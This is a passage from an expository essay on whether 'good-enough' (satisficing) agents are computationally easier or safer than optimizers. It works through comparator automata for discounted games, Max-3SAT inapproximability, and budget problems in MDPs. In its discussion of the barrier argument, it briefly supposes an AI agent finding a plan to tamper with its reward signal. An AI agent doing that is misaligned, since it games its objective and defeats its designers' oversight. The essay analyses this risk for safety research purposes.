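In the example, no move costs more than 3, so the rest of the play never costs more than 3 + 3/2 + 3/4 + … = 6. This leaves few budgets to consider:

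- With 6 or more, the robot can afford anything that might happen.
- With less than 0, it has already failed, because no move has a negative cost. (If moves can have negative costs, the cutoff is lower.)
- Starting from a whole number, the budget stays a whole number, because d and all the costs are whole numbers. The only other possibilities are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

A finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, can therefore track the budget. Bansal and colleagues call theirs a comparator automaton. Combining its six undecided budgets with the three places gives 18 positions, plus one outcome for success and one for failure.

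With a threshold of 3, the robot can start in the hall with a budget of 3 and go to the gate, which leaves a budget of 2 × (3 − 1) = 4. If the opponent makes it wait, the budget rises to 2 × (4 − 1) = 6, and the robot has succeeded. If the opponent sends it back, it is in the hall with a budget of 2 × (4 − 2) = 4. It then returns to the gate, which raises the budget to 6. So the robot can meet this threshold without using the lab.

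With a threshold of 2, going to the gate fails because the opponent sends the robot back to the hall with a budget of 0, and from there both routes lead below zero. The lab route works because it takes the budget from 2 to 4 and back to 2, and the robot can repeat this forever. With a threshold of 1, both routes fail.

The robot meets the threshold if its budget never falls below zero. This is a safety game, in which a player wins by staying out of certain positions forever. If the total must be strictly below the threshold, the robot has to reach a budget that more than covers every possible future. This is a reachability game, in which a player wins by getting to certain positions.

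Both kinds of game are easy to solve. For a safety game, a program marks the failed positions as lost and works backwards. It marks a position where the opponent moves as lost if any move leads to a lost position, and a position where the robot moves as lost if every move does. When no more positions can be marked, the robot can win from all the unmarked ones. This takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

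The total time is therefore proportional to (|V| + |E|)·μ·n. It grows with μ because larger costs allow more undecided budgets. The factor n is the number of digits needed to write the threshold in base d, counting a repeating block once. A fractional threshold needs a separate set of budgets for each digit.

For a game with 10,000 states, 20,000 moves, costs up to 5 and a one-digit threshold, this formula gives 150,000. For value iteration, |V|²·|E| is 2 trillion. Both figures omit constant factors, and the second also omits logarithms.

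### The experiment

Bansal and colleagues built 291 games from a standard collection of temporal-logic specifications and assigned random costs to the moves. The games ranged from 3 to more than 50,000 states. All used a discount factor of 2, and the main comparison used a threshold of 3 and costs of at most 5.

Value iteration, used to find the optimum, solved no game with 200 or more states. The automaton method solved games across the whole range of sizes, including those with over 50,000 states. On a separate series of games that doubled in size at each step, the automaton method's running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of states, while value iteration's grew much faster.

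In another test, the game stayed fixed while the threshold varied. The automaton's running time hardly changed. Checking the threshold by value iteration was fast for some thresholds and slow for others, and it was slowest near the optimum.

These settings suit the automaton because small costs and a one-digit threshold keep μ and n small, and integer budgets avoid the exact fractions that slow down value iteration. For a game with 100 states and 200 moves, the two formulas are equal when μ·n is about 6,700. With costs in the tens of thousands, value iteration could be faster even with a one-digit threshold.

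### Where the advantage disappears

Bansal and colleagues prove that the automaton also needs a discount factor d that is a whole number. With d = 3/2, a budget of 1 grows to 3/2, 9/4 and 27/8 if the next three moves are free. The denominators keep doubling, so no finite list of budgets is enough.

This is a severe restriction, because the smallest allowed value is 2, and with d = 2 a cost ten moves away counts less than a thousandth as much as a cost now. Planning problems often need a discount closer to 1% per step, which means d = 100/99. Steep discounting is also a poor model of batteries, since a unit of charge used tomorrow drains a battery as much as one used today.

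Precise thresholds remove the advantage too. To find the optimum by binary search, the robot's designers would have to narrow the range until only one candidate fraction remained. Starting from the range 0 to 6, this takes 15 threshold checks in the three-state game, and the last threshold has 14 binary digits after the point.

For larger games with d = 2, the search needs about 4|V| checks and thresholds with about 4|V| digits. If each check adds a digit, the values of n sum to about 8|V|². Multiplying this by the time for a one-digit check gives 8|V|²·(|V| + |E|)·μ. Every state has at least one outgoing move, so |V| + |E| is at most 2|E|, and the total grows like |V|²·|E|·μ. This is the bound for value iteration without its logarithms but with an extra factor of μ. The saving therefore depends on checking only a few thresholds, each with few digits.

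### Optimization algorithms in late 2026

Value iteration is also only one way to find the optimum. Policy iteration starts with a strategy, computes how well it does against the best reply, switches to better moves where it finds any, and repeats. Researchers already knew that policy iteration takes polynomial time for any fixed discount factor, including the 2 used in the experiment. So the experiment shows a large practical difference between two tractable tasks, and the comparison might look different with policy iteration.

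The hard case was a discount factor that is part of the input and can be extremely close to 1. Value iteration may then need exponentially many rounds. This case was solved in stages in 2026.

*Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo, 2026) studies games in which an adversary chooses the graph, the discount factor and the rewards, and then independent random noise changes each reward slightly. It proves that variants of policy iteration take polynomial time on average over the noise, with a bound that grows as the noise gets smaller. *Smoothed analysis of policy iteration and value iteration* (Loff and Skomra, 2026) independently analyses both methods. These results explain why hard instances are rare in practice but leave the worst case open.

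In October, *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) gave a quasipolynomial worst-case bound on running time. A quasipolynomial, such as n^(log n), grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. The algorithm starts with a cube that contains the solution and repeatedly cuts its width by an eighth in every direction. The method also covers games with chance moves. OpenAI released quasipolynomial algorithms for several related games at the same time.

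In November 2026, Lu, Xiao and Fang proved in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* that a program can solve games without chance moves exactly in polynomial time, for every discount factor. Their algorithm keeps a strategy for each player and computes what each strategy guarantees. The true value lies between the two guarantees, and each round at least halves the largest distance between them. One subroutine adapts a construction from OpenAI's new algorithm for linear programming.

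These games therefore do not support the barrier argument. They never did when the discount factor was fixed, and the optimum is now tractable for every discount factor.

The argument about computation is stronger, because a polynomial bound can still be useless in practice. The number of queries in the adapted subroutine grows roughly like |V|⁶⁰. With the published constants, a single call on the three-state game would make more than 10⁵¹ queries. The algorithm is impractical in this form, and a fast check of a coarse threshold remains valuable. But the relevant comparison is with practical policy iteration, which the 2021 experiment did not include.

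### Adding explicit rules

The automaton method's most useful property for safety may be that it can handle rules as well as costs. Suppose people work in the lab and the robot must never enter it. The optimal strategy breaks this rule on its first move, but with a threshold of 3, the robot can obey it by using the gate.

The designers can enforce a ban this simple without satisficing. They can delete the lab from the graph, along with any state from which the opponent could force the robot into it, and then optimize over what remains. The optimal cost rises from 2 to 8/3. Bansal and colleagues report that optimization does not extend to temporal requirements in general, but they make an exception for very simple safety rules like this one.

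Rules about what the robot must eventually do can leave it with no optimal strategy. Suppose it may use the lab but must visit the gate at least once. Going to the gate first raises the guaranteed total from 2 to 2.5. Making one trip through the lab before the visit lowers this to 2.125, and making two lowers it to about 2.03. Each further trip lowers the total a little more, but a robot that postpones the visit forever breaks the rule, so no strategy that obeys the rule is optimal.

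Any threshold above 2 avoids this problem. With a threshold of 2.01, the robot can make three trips through the lab and then visit the gate, for a guaranteed total of about 2.008. It could also wait much longer, since "eventually" sets no deadline. If the delay matters, the designers can require a visit within the first ten moves.

A program combines a threshold with a rule by running a second automaton alongside the budget. For the gate visit, this automaton only has to record whether the visit has happened. More complicated rules, such as "visit the gate again and again", lead to a parity game, in which every position has a number and the winner depends on whether the largest number that occurs infinitely often is even or odd. The size of this game grows in proportion to |V|, μ, n and the size of the automaton for the rule.

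The November result helps here too. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes solving parity games in polynomial time as a longstanding open problem, and notes that a polynomial algorithm for discounted games whose discount factor is part of the input would resolve it. Lu and colleagues give such an algorithm.

Bansal's thesis explains why value iteration is harder to combine with temporal rules. Value iteration works with numbers, while methods for temporal rules work with the structure of automata and graphs, so programs usually have to handle the two parts in sequence. When the budget is also expressed as an automaton, a single search covers both the budget and the rules.

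The method also shows when a rule and a threshold conflict. If the designers ban the lab and set the threshold at 2.5, the program reports that no strategy satisfies both, because avoiding the lab costs at least 8/3. The designers learn this before the robot moves and can decide whether to relax the threshold or the ban.

The threshold alone would not keep the robot out of the lab. With a threshold of 3, its first move into the lab has zero cost and brings the budget to 6, which is enough to cover any later sequence of moves. A program that checks only costs would have no basis for choosing the gate over the lab. The threshold allows a safe strategy, but the designers still have to know that the lab is dangerous and write the ban.

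The guarantee covers every move the opponent can make in the graph, but no others. If the real gate sometimes opens into the lab and the designers left that move out, the robot can end up in the lab even though its strategy provably avoids it in the graph.

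## Max-3SAT: a threshold where easy becomes hard

In the graph games, satisficing and optimizing differed in speed, but both took polynomial time. The gap is much sharper in Max-3SAT, a puzzle about true-or-false choices. A simple program can always reach 7/8 of the best possible score, but guaranteeing any larger fixed fraction is NP-hard.

### Pleasing seven guests in eight

A caterer has to decide which dishes to serve at a banquet. Each guest has three wishes, each to have a different dish either served or left out. A guest is content if the menu grants at least one wish.

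| Guest | Wishes |
|---|---|
| 1 | Soup, fish, rice |
| 2 | Soup, no fish, cake |
| 3 | Soup, no rice, no cake |
| 4 | No soup, no fish, no rice |

Formally, each dish is a true-or-false variable, each guest is a clause, and the whole list is a formula. 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some menu pleases every guest, is NP-complete. Max-3SAT is the problem of finding a menu that pleases as many guests as possible.

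The caterer can do quite well by tossing a coin for each dish. A guest is disappointed only if all three coins land the wrong way, which happens with probability 1/8. A random menu therefore pleases 7/8 of the guests on average, or 3.5 of these four and 700 at a banquet for 800.

With the method of conditional expectations, the caterer can guarantee at least the average number of content guests by replacing the coin tosses, one at a time, with whichever choice gives the higher average. If the caterer serves soup, guests 1, 2 and 3 are content. Guest 4 has two wishes left and will be content with probability 3/4, so the average is now 3.75. Without soup, guest 4 is content and each of the others will be with probability 3/4, for an average of 3.25, so the caterer serves soup. Leaving out the fish then makes guest 4 content as well, and the rice and cake no longer matter.

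The method always works because the average before each choice is halfway between the averages after its two outcomes, as 3.5 is between 3.25 and 3.75, so choosing the better outcome never lowers the average. With 800 guests, the average starts at 700 and cannot fall. Once the caterer has settled every dish, the average equals the actual number of content guests, which is therefore at least 700. For 200 dishes, a computer can calculate the 400 averages over 800 guests in a fraction of a second.

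At some banquets, no menu does better. For example, three dishes allow eight combinations of wishes, and if 100 guests have each combination, every menu disappoints exactly 100 of the 800 guests.

An algorithm's approximation ratio is the fraction of the best possible value that it guarantees on every input. The method's ratio is 7/8, because no menu can please more than 800 guests, so one that pleases 700 achieves at least 7/8 of the best possible result.

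### Håstad's theorem and checkable proofs

Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that guaranteeing a ratio of 7/8 + ε is NP-hard for every ε above zero, a result stated in *No polynomial-time 7/8-approximation algorithm for MAX SAT* (Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues, 2026). A fast algorithm that guaranteed 88% instead of 87.5% would therefore yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. This remains true even if the caterer knows in advance that some menu pleases everyone. The theorem concerns fixed fractions of ever larger formulas, so it does not imply that pleasing 701 guests instead of 700 at one banquet is hard.

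The proof builds on the PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem from the early 1990s. Ordinarily, a checker has to read a whole proof, because a single mistake could be anywhere. If a menu disappoints one guest out of 800, an inspector who asks three guests at random will miss that guest 99.6% of the time. According to the PCP theorem, every "yes" answer to a problem in NP has a proof in a special format that makes such spot checks reliable. The checker reads a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes, but if the answer is "no", every supposed proof fails with at least some fixed probability.

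The survey *Inapproximability of Combinatorial Optimization Problems* explains how such a checker leads to Max-3SAT:

1. Take a question in NP, such as whether a driver has a route of at most 480 minutes, and treat each bit of its checkable proof as a variable.
2. Use a checker designed by Håstad, which reads three bits and tests whether the number of ones among them is even or, in some checks, odd. Each possible check is then an equation in three variables. The checker makes so few random choices that the number of equations grows only polynomially.
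3. If the route exists, some proof satisfies nearly all the equations. If it doesn't, no proof satisfies much more than half.
4. Replace each equation with four clauses. Of the eight possible values of three bits, four break the equation, and each clause rules out one of them. If the equation holds, all four clauses are true; if it fails, exactly three are.

Suppose there are 200 equations, and so 800 clauses. If the route exists, some assignment satisfies nearly all 800. If it doesn't, at most about 100 equations can hold. Each equation that holds gives four true clauses and each broken one gives three, so at most about 700 clauses can be true. An algorithm that guaranteed 88% would satisfy about 704 clauses in the first case but could not reach that number in the second, provided the errors in "nearly" and "about" are small enough, so we could tell from its score whether the route exists.

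In a lecture in *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010), Dana Moshkovitz calls telling such cases apart a gap problem. If a gap problem is NP-hard, any approximation good enough to solve it is also NP-hard.

This construction covers formulas that are almost satisfiable. Håstad needed a different checker for fully satisfiable ones, because a program can easily solve a system of equations by elimination if all of them can hold at once. If even a tiny share of the equations must fail, however, it is NP-hard to guarantee satisfying any fixed fraction above half of them, as *On Approximability of Satisfiable k-CSPs* (2024) recounts.

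### Where the cliff lies

The quality at which a guarantee becomes NP-hard, which we can call the cliff, varies enormously between problems:

| Problem | A fast algorithm can guarantee | NP-hard to guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | Any fixed percentage below 100% of the best value | The exact optimum |
| Max-3SAT | 7/8 of the best value | Any fixed fraction above 7/8 |
| Set cover | About ln n times the smallest number of sets | (1 − ε) ln n times the smallest number |
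| Maximum clique | Within a factor of about n | Within a factor of n^(1−ε) |

In the knapsack problem, an investor might have to choose among 100 projects, each with a cost and a payoff, without exceeding a budget. An exact method builds a table of the cheapest selection for every possible total payoff. Each extra digit in the payoffs makes this table ten times longer, so the method is slow in the worst case.

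The investor can shrink the table by rounding the payoffs. If the most valuable affordable project pays $1 billion, rounding every payoff down to a multiple of $100,000 removes at most $10 million across all hundred projects. The best selection pays at least $1 billion, so the result is within 1% of the best. The table now has at most a million rows and takes about 100 million steps to fill. Getting within 0.1% takes ten times as many steps.

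The goal in set cover is to choose the fewest sites, such as fire stations, that together serve every neighbourhood. Repeatedly picking the site that serves the most unserved neighbourhoods gives the guarantee in the table. For 1,000 neighbourhoods, that could mean about seven times as many stations as necessary.

A clique is a group of people who are all friends with one another, and the maximum clique problem is to find the largest one in a network of n people. A single person counts as a clique, so picking anyone comes within a factor of n of the largest. *On the Work of Madhu Sudan* notes that improving this factor to n^(1−ε) is NP-hard for every ε above zero. With ε = 1/2 and a million people, an algorithm would only have to find 32 mutual friends in a network that contains a group of 32,000, and even a guarantee this weak is NP-hard in general. *Approximation thresholds for combinatorial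 optimization problems* describes approximation algorithms as "almost helpless" on this problem.

Small changes to a problem also move the threshold. If guests have at most two wishes each, it is about 94%. If they can have any number, Brakensiek and colleagues show that it is below 87.34%, while the best algorithm with a rigorous guarantee reaches 79.68%. Both thresholds depend on the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI proved in October 2026, as Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The Mathocalypse*. The conjecture implies that for every problem of satisfying as many small constraints as possible, the threshold is where semidefinite programming, a standard technique, reaches its limit.

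### What the cost argument needs

The computational argument for good-enough agents works only if users need a quality below the threshold. If the client will accept any menu that pleases 85% of the guests, an agent can produce one with very little computation, and a rival that searches for the best menu does unnecessary work. But finding a menu that pleases 90% whenever one exists is NP-hard, so a client who wants that gives the good-enough agent a hard problem too.

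Competing well can also conflict with being safe. A fast knapsack agent competes well because it gets within 1% of the optimum, but that makes it almost a maximizer, with the same dangers as the railway agent. A fast clique agent may be very far from the optimum, but then few people would want to use it.

A moderate threshold also doesn't determine which guests will be disappointed. Suppose one guest can safely eat only three of the dishes and wishes for those. A menu that pleases 700 people may include none of those dishes. The caterer can prevent this by counting that guest as 115 people. The total weight is then 914, and the method of conditional expectations leaves at most 1/8 of it, or 114.25, unsatisfied. This guest must therefore be satisfied, since a weight of 115 exceeds that limit.

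But at most seven guests can each have more than 1/8 of the total weight. If hundreds of guests have needs like this, deciding whether any menu meets all of them is 3SAT. In the graph games, an easy threshold was still easy to reach with an added rule. Here the threshold is easy to reach, but enforcing enough safety rules can be as hard as any problem in NP.

### Worst cases and ordinary cases

Håstad's theorem rules out even close approximations only in the worst case, so it lends limited support to the barrier argument, that hardness keeps agents away from harmful optima. If P ≠ NP, every fast algorithm falls short on some formulas, but some may still find the optimum on nearly all the formulas anyone cares about.

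Programs called SAT solvers often do this. A typical solver guesses the value of one variable, works out what the guess forces, and continues. When it reaches a contradiction, it adds a clause that rules out the combination of guesses responsible, then backs up. In a formula that describes a computer chip, for example, one such clause can eliminate a vast number of assignments. Solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that people now rarely meet a problem they can't solve unless they go looking for one.

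Whether a problem is hard in practice depends on where it comes from, but hard formulas aren't always contrived. These solvers can fail on random 3SAT formulas with only a thousand variables when there are a little over four clauses per variable, near the point where most formulas stop being satisfiable.

The barrier argument works only if harmful plans are hard to find in the situations agents actually meet, and Håstad's theorem gives no reason to expect that they are. A plan to tamper with a reward signal probably has more in common with a chip design than with a random formula, since it consists of steps with predictable effects. Even on the hardest formulas, the threshold is 7/8 because of how clauses work. The point at which a proxy becomes harmful depends instead on the designers' mistakes, so the two need not coincide.

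### When believed hardness fails

Cryptographers have better grounds for claiming a computational barrier, because they deliberately generate problems that should be hard in nearly every case. But they usually cannot prove that these problems are hard, and rely instead on experts having tried and failed to solve them.

In July 2026, an AI model working with one researcher found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model was Claude Mythos Preview and that the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Each extra bit of key strength doubles the attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits would cut the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, a factor of 18 quintillion. The attack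 affected no system in use, but if a problem is a barrier only because nobody has found a shortcut, it may not remain one once AI systems join the search.

In October 2026, OpenAI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that every algorithm for 3SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is some constant above zero. The exponent in OpenAI's algorithm grows more slowly than n. Anthropic published its own algorithm in *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Håstad's theorem is unaffected, since it assumes only that P ≠ NP.

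The result has had no practical effect so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow adds in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the result gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, the driver's search for a shortest route. The best algorithms for that problem still take roughly 2ⁿ steps.

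Bill Gasarch, Fortnow's co-blogger, responded to these events by publishing a list of reasons to believe that P ≠ NP, which he had written two years earlier. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), he notes that many people have failed to find a fast algorithm for satisfiability, but does not count this as mathematical evidence. He finds it more compelling that such an algorithm would solve every problem in NP. That reason still holds because the new 3SAT algorithms are far from polynomial.

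P versus NP was still open on December 3, 2026, when Fortnow predicted in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he would not see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". In November, Anthropic and OpenAI had released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which show that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that these proofs provide no technique for ruling out fast algorithms of every other kind. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% when the Exponential Time Hypothesis fell, and later put it at 96% in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

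Fortnow also points out that whether P equals NP may matter less in practice than it seems. If they are equal, the algorithm could be too slow to use, and if they are not, solvers and neural networks could still handle the problems people care about. A proof that P ≠ NP would make the jump in difficulty at Håstad's threshold certain, but an agent would still encounter it only on hard formulas.

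## Planning under uncertainty: when the threshold is harder than the optimum

In Max-3SAT, low thresholds are easy to meet and high ones are hard, but in planning under uncertainty, even deciding whether a threshold can be met may be harder than finding the optimum. A program can quickly find the policy with the highest expected reward, but deciding whether any policy stays within a budget with a required probability may be far harder.

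### A van that wears out

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of an agent that acts step by step in a world with chance events. It consists of a list of states, a list of actions, the reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of the possible next states, which depend only on the current state and action.

Suppose a delivery van is either sound or worn. Each morning, the driver either drives it or has it serviced, which takes the whole day.

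| State | Action | Reward | State the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Drive | 7 | Sound or worn, with probability 1/2 each |
| Sound | Service | 0 | Sound |
| Worn | Drive | 2 | Worn |
| Worn | Service | 0 | Sound |

Each day's reward counts 80% as much as the previous day's. Let x be the best expected total from a sound van and y the best from a worn one. Neither can be lower than what an action yields today plus 80% of what it leads to, which gives four inequalities:

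- Driving a sound van: x ≥ 7 + 0.4x + 0.4y
- Servicing a sound van: x ≥ 0.8x
- Driving a worn van: y ≥ 2 + 0.8y
- Servicing a worn van: y ≥ 0.8x

The smallest numbers that satisfy all four are x = 25 and y = 20. The first and last inequalities then hold with equality, so the best policy is to drive a sound van and service a worn one.

Minimizing x + y under these inequalities is a linear program. The same method works for any finite MDP with discounted rewards, using one variable per state and one inequality for each action in each state. With 100 states and two actions in each, there are far too many policies to check one by one, but the linear program has only 100 variables and 200 inequalities.

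This makes optimizing tractable as long as someone can list the states. A world of 300 switches has about 10⁹⁰ states, so no computer could even write down its linear program.

### The 2026 algorithm for linear programming

Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that the ellipsoid method can solve linear programs in polynomial time. But as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the number of arithmetic operations in that method can grow with the number of digits in the data. If the probability of wear were 0.5000000001 instead of 0.5, the method might need more steps, even though the van still has two states and two actions. The number of operations in a strongly polynomial algorithm, by contrast, depends only on how many variables and inequalities there are.

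Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (1995), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, noted that nobody knew of such an algorithm for MDPs. As in the graph games, discount factors close to 1 were the hard case. Value iteration can need a number of rounds proportional to 1/(1 − γ) · log(1/(1 − γ)), where γ is the discount factor. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds one digit to the input but multiplies that number of rounds by more than ten.

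*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) describes several results, including a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming that OpenAI released on 24 November 2026. The best policy for a discounted MDP can be found by solving a linear program, so the number of operations needed to find it can now depend only on the numbers of states and actions, not on the discount factor.

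This result changes little for the safety argument, because planning in an MDP was already tractable. Littman and colleagues thought the complexity results of their time were of marginal use to practitioners, and the same may be true of this one.

### Planning up to a deadline

The optimum can be much harder to find if the agent has a deadline. On the last day, servicing a worn van earns nothing, so the driver should drive it and earn 2. With two days left, servicing it first is better, because that earns 0.8 × 7 = 5.6, while driving on both days earns 3.6. The best action therefore depends on how many days are left. A deadline of a billion days takes only ten digits to write, so even a short problem description can cover a huge number of days.

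Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues proved in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (2018) that deciding whether a given first action is optimal is then EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME is the class of yes-or-no problems solvable in exponential time. Its hardest problems, which include this one, provably have no polynomial-time solution, whether or not P equals NP. The problem is easy only if the number of steps is at most polynomial in the size of the MDP.

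Balaji and colleagues left open how hard it is to decide whether some policy reaches a given expected reward by the deadline. Satisficing could turn out to be easier than optimizing in this case.

Much of the difficulty comes from actions whose values are almost equal. Over a long horizon, the exact values can have exponentially many digits, and the last digit may determine which action is better. Getting close to the optimum can still be easy. In the van example, all rewards after the first 50 days are worth at most 0.0005 in total at the start, so a driver who plans those 50 days well and then does anything loses no more than that. The same was true of AIXI's near-ties.

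### Two ways to be good enough

A satisficer in an MDP might require its expected reward to reach a threshold. Checking whether this is possible is as easy as optimizing, since a program can compute the optimum and compare it with the threshold. If the driver wants an expected reward of at least 18 from a sound van, the driver can get it, because the optimum is 25. Never servicing the van also meets the threshold, with an expected reward of 18.3.

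People often care about how likely a plan is to work, not about its average result. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) gives the example of someone who must not be late and may do better to walk than to wait for a bus that is faster on average. The paper considers an MDP in which every move has a whole-number cost and the agent eventually reaches a goal. Its *cost problem* is to decide whether some policy keeps the total cost within a budget with at least a given probability.

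A policy may have to take into account how much time has already been used. In a delivery version of one of Haase and Kiefer's examples, a driver has five hours left for a round trip. The outward leg takes one hour or three, with equal probability. On the way back, the ring road always takes three hours, while the bridge takes one hour or six, again with equal probability. The driver has to choose a route back before knowing how long the bridge will take.

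| Policy for the way back | Possible totals, in hours | Chance of at most 5 hours | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the ring road | 4, 6 | 1/2 | 5 |
| Always the bridge | 2, 4, 7, 9 | 1/2 | 5.5 |
| Ring road if the first leg took one hour, bridge if it took three | 4, 9 | 3/4 | 5.25 |

The driver always makes the choice at the same place, so a policy based only on location cannot do better than 1/2, even if it randomizes. A policy that also uses the hours already spent achieves 3/4. This policy takes longer on average than always using the ring road, so minimizing expected time would not produce it.

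Under this policy, a driver who is behind schedule gambles. After a three-hour outward leg, the ring road would make the driver one hour late for certain, while the bridge gives an even chance of being on time or four hours late. Both kinds of lateness count equally as failures under the requirement, so the driver takes the bridge. If driving for nine hours is dangerous, the satisficer is less safe here than a driver who minimizes expected time.

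Conditional value-at-risk, a risk measure that averages the worst outcomes, would differ between the two policies. In the worst quarter of cases, the gambling policy takes nine hours and the ring road policy takes six.

### Why budgets are hard

A program can solve the cost problem by making a separate copy of each state for every amount the agent might have spent. In the driver's case this adds only a handful of states. But a budget of $10 million, counted in cents, needs about a billion copies of each state, although the budget takes only ten digits to write. The running time is pseudo-polynomial, meaning it is polynomial in the budget's value but exponential in its number of digits.

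Haase and Kiefer show that a much better method is unlikely. If the agent can never return to a state, the cost problem is PSPACE-complete, even with a single budget. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, and most computer scientists believe it is larger. If the agent can return to earlier states, the problem is EXPTIME-complete when the requirement can combine several limits, such as "at most 100 but not at most 90". Haase and Kiefer leave open whether it is as hard with a single budget.

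The PSPACE proof starts from a game played on a list of numbers. The player chooses whether to take the first number, a coin flip determines whether the second is taken, the player chooses again for the third, and so on. The player wins if the numbers taken add up to exactly T. With the list 3, 2, 2 and T = 5, the player can always win by taking the 3 and then taking the last 2 only if the coin flip excluded the first 2. In general, deciding whether the player can always win is PSPACE-complete.

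Haase and Kiefer turn the game into a cost problem by treating its numbers as costs. A budget only stops the agent from spending too much, so they also give it a reason not to spend too little. Each unit of cost has a tiny probability, 1/M, of taking the agent straight to the goal, and an agent that reaches the end of the list is made to exceed the budget. An agent that spends C on the list without going over budget succeeds with a probability of about C/M, so it tries to spend exactly the budget. If the required probability is set precisely enough, the agent can meet it only if the player can always reach T.

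Even checking a finished plan can be hard. In the route example, the driver could check that a route fits within the shift by adding up the travel times of its legs. When those times are random, calculating whether the route fits within the shift with a given probability is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

Yet both results depend on exact thresholds, and a little slack makes the problems much easier. To check a plan, a program can simulate it 10,000 times, which typically estimates its probability of success to within half a percentage point. Finding a plan also becomes easier if a slight overrun is acceptable, because costs can be rounded as in the knapsack problem. Suppose a project has at most 50 stages and a budget of $10 million. Rounding every cost down to a multiple of $2,000 leaves only about 5,000 amounts to track. If the client tolerates an overrun of up to 50 × $2,000 =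 $100,000, or 1%, the best policy for the rounded costs succeeds at least as often as the best policy for the real costs does within the original budget.

Optimizing the budget adds little difficulty. Haase and Kiefer prove that binary search can find the smallest budget that suffices with a given probability, using polynomially many calls to a method for the cost problem. The jump in difficulty therefore comes from replacing an average with a probability, not from seeking the smallest budget instead of one that is good enough.

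### Several requirements at once

Designers rarely have just one requirement. They may want a delivery within one hour in half of all cases and within two hours in 95% of them, with a separate limit on fuel. Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes*, call such a combination a percentile query. Together with the results above, their analysis gives a varied picture:

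| What the policy must achieve | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| An expected discounted reward of at least v | Polynomial |
| Reaching one given place with a given probability | Polynomial |
| Visiting several places, each with its own probability | PSPACE-hard |
| Keeping one total cost within budget with a given probability | PSPACE-hard |
| The same for several totals whose costs can be positive or negative | Undecidable |

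"Undecidable" means uncomputable, for a yes-or-no problem. Totals with mixed signs are quite ordinary, since a battery that recharges has them.

Deciding whether a policy can meet a probability threshold is not always hard. For example, linear programming can find the policy most likely to reach a particular place. The problem becomes hard when the agent's choice of action has to depend on a running total or on which places it has already visited.

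For fixed requirements, most of Randour and colleagues' algorithms take polynomial time in the size of the MDP. The time can grow exponentially with the requirements, but the researchers expect a typical application to have a large model and a short list of requirements. For discounted totals, the exact problem is not known to be decidable, so their algorithm allows a small zone of uncertainty around each threshold.

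The policies themselves can become complicated. For example, an inspector might pass 20 pairs of buildings. On the way out, chance determines which building in each pair the inspector visits, and on the way back the inspector must visit the other one. A controller that does this reliably needs 2²⁰ internal states, or about a million, so a table listing an action for each state would be enormous. But a short program could do the same job with 20 bits of memory, one for each pair.

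Some queries also require a random choice. If one road always satisfies only the first requirement and another always satisfies only the second, an agent that must satisfy each in half of all cases has to toss a coin. The probabilities apply to each requirement separately, so an agent that keeps to its time limit in 95% of cases and its fuel limit in 95% may break at least one of them in up to 10%. Designers who want both limits to hold together have to specify that.

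### When the agent cannot see the state

So far the agent has known which state it is in. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), it receives only observations, which may give little information about the state.

Suppose the driver can't see whether the van is worn and gets the accounts only at the end of the year. The van is certainly sound after a service, sound with probability 1/2 after one day of driving, and sound with probability 1/4 after two. The best policy is to have it serviced after every two days of driving, which gives an expected total of 21.7, compared with 25 for a driver who can see the wear.

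This case is simple because the driver learns nothing between services. If the van also makes a noise on some days, and does so more often when it is worn, there are about a billion possible records of noise and silence over 30 days. The best action may depend on which record the driver has observed.

Even the expected-reward threshold is hard in a POMDP. Leike and Hutter cite a proof that deciding whether some policy exceeds a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete for finite horizons in which the number of steps is no larger than the description of the problem. This holds even if the agent's actions only gather information and never change the hidden state, as when a doctor orders tests before any treatment.

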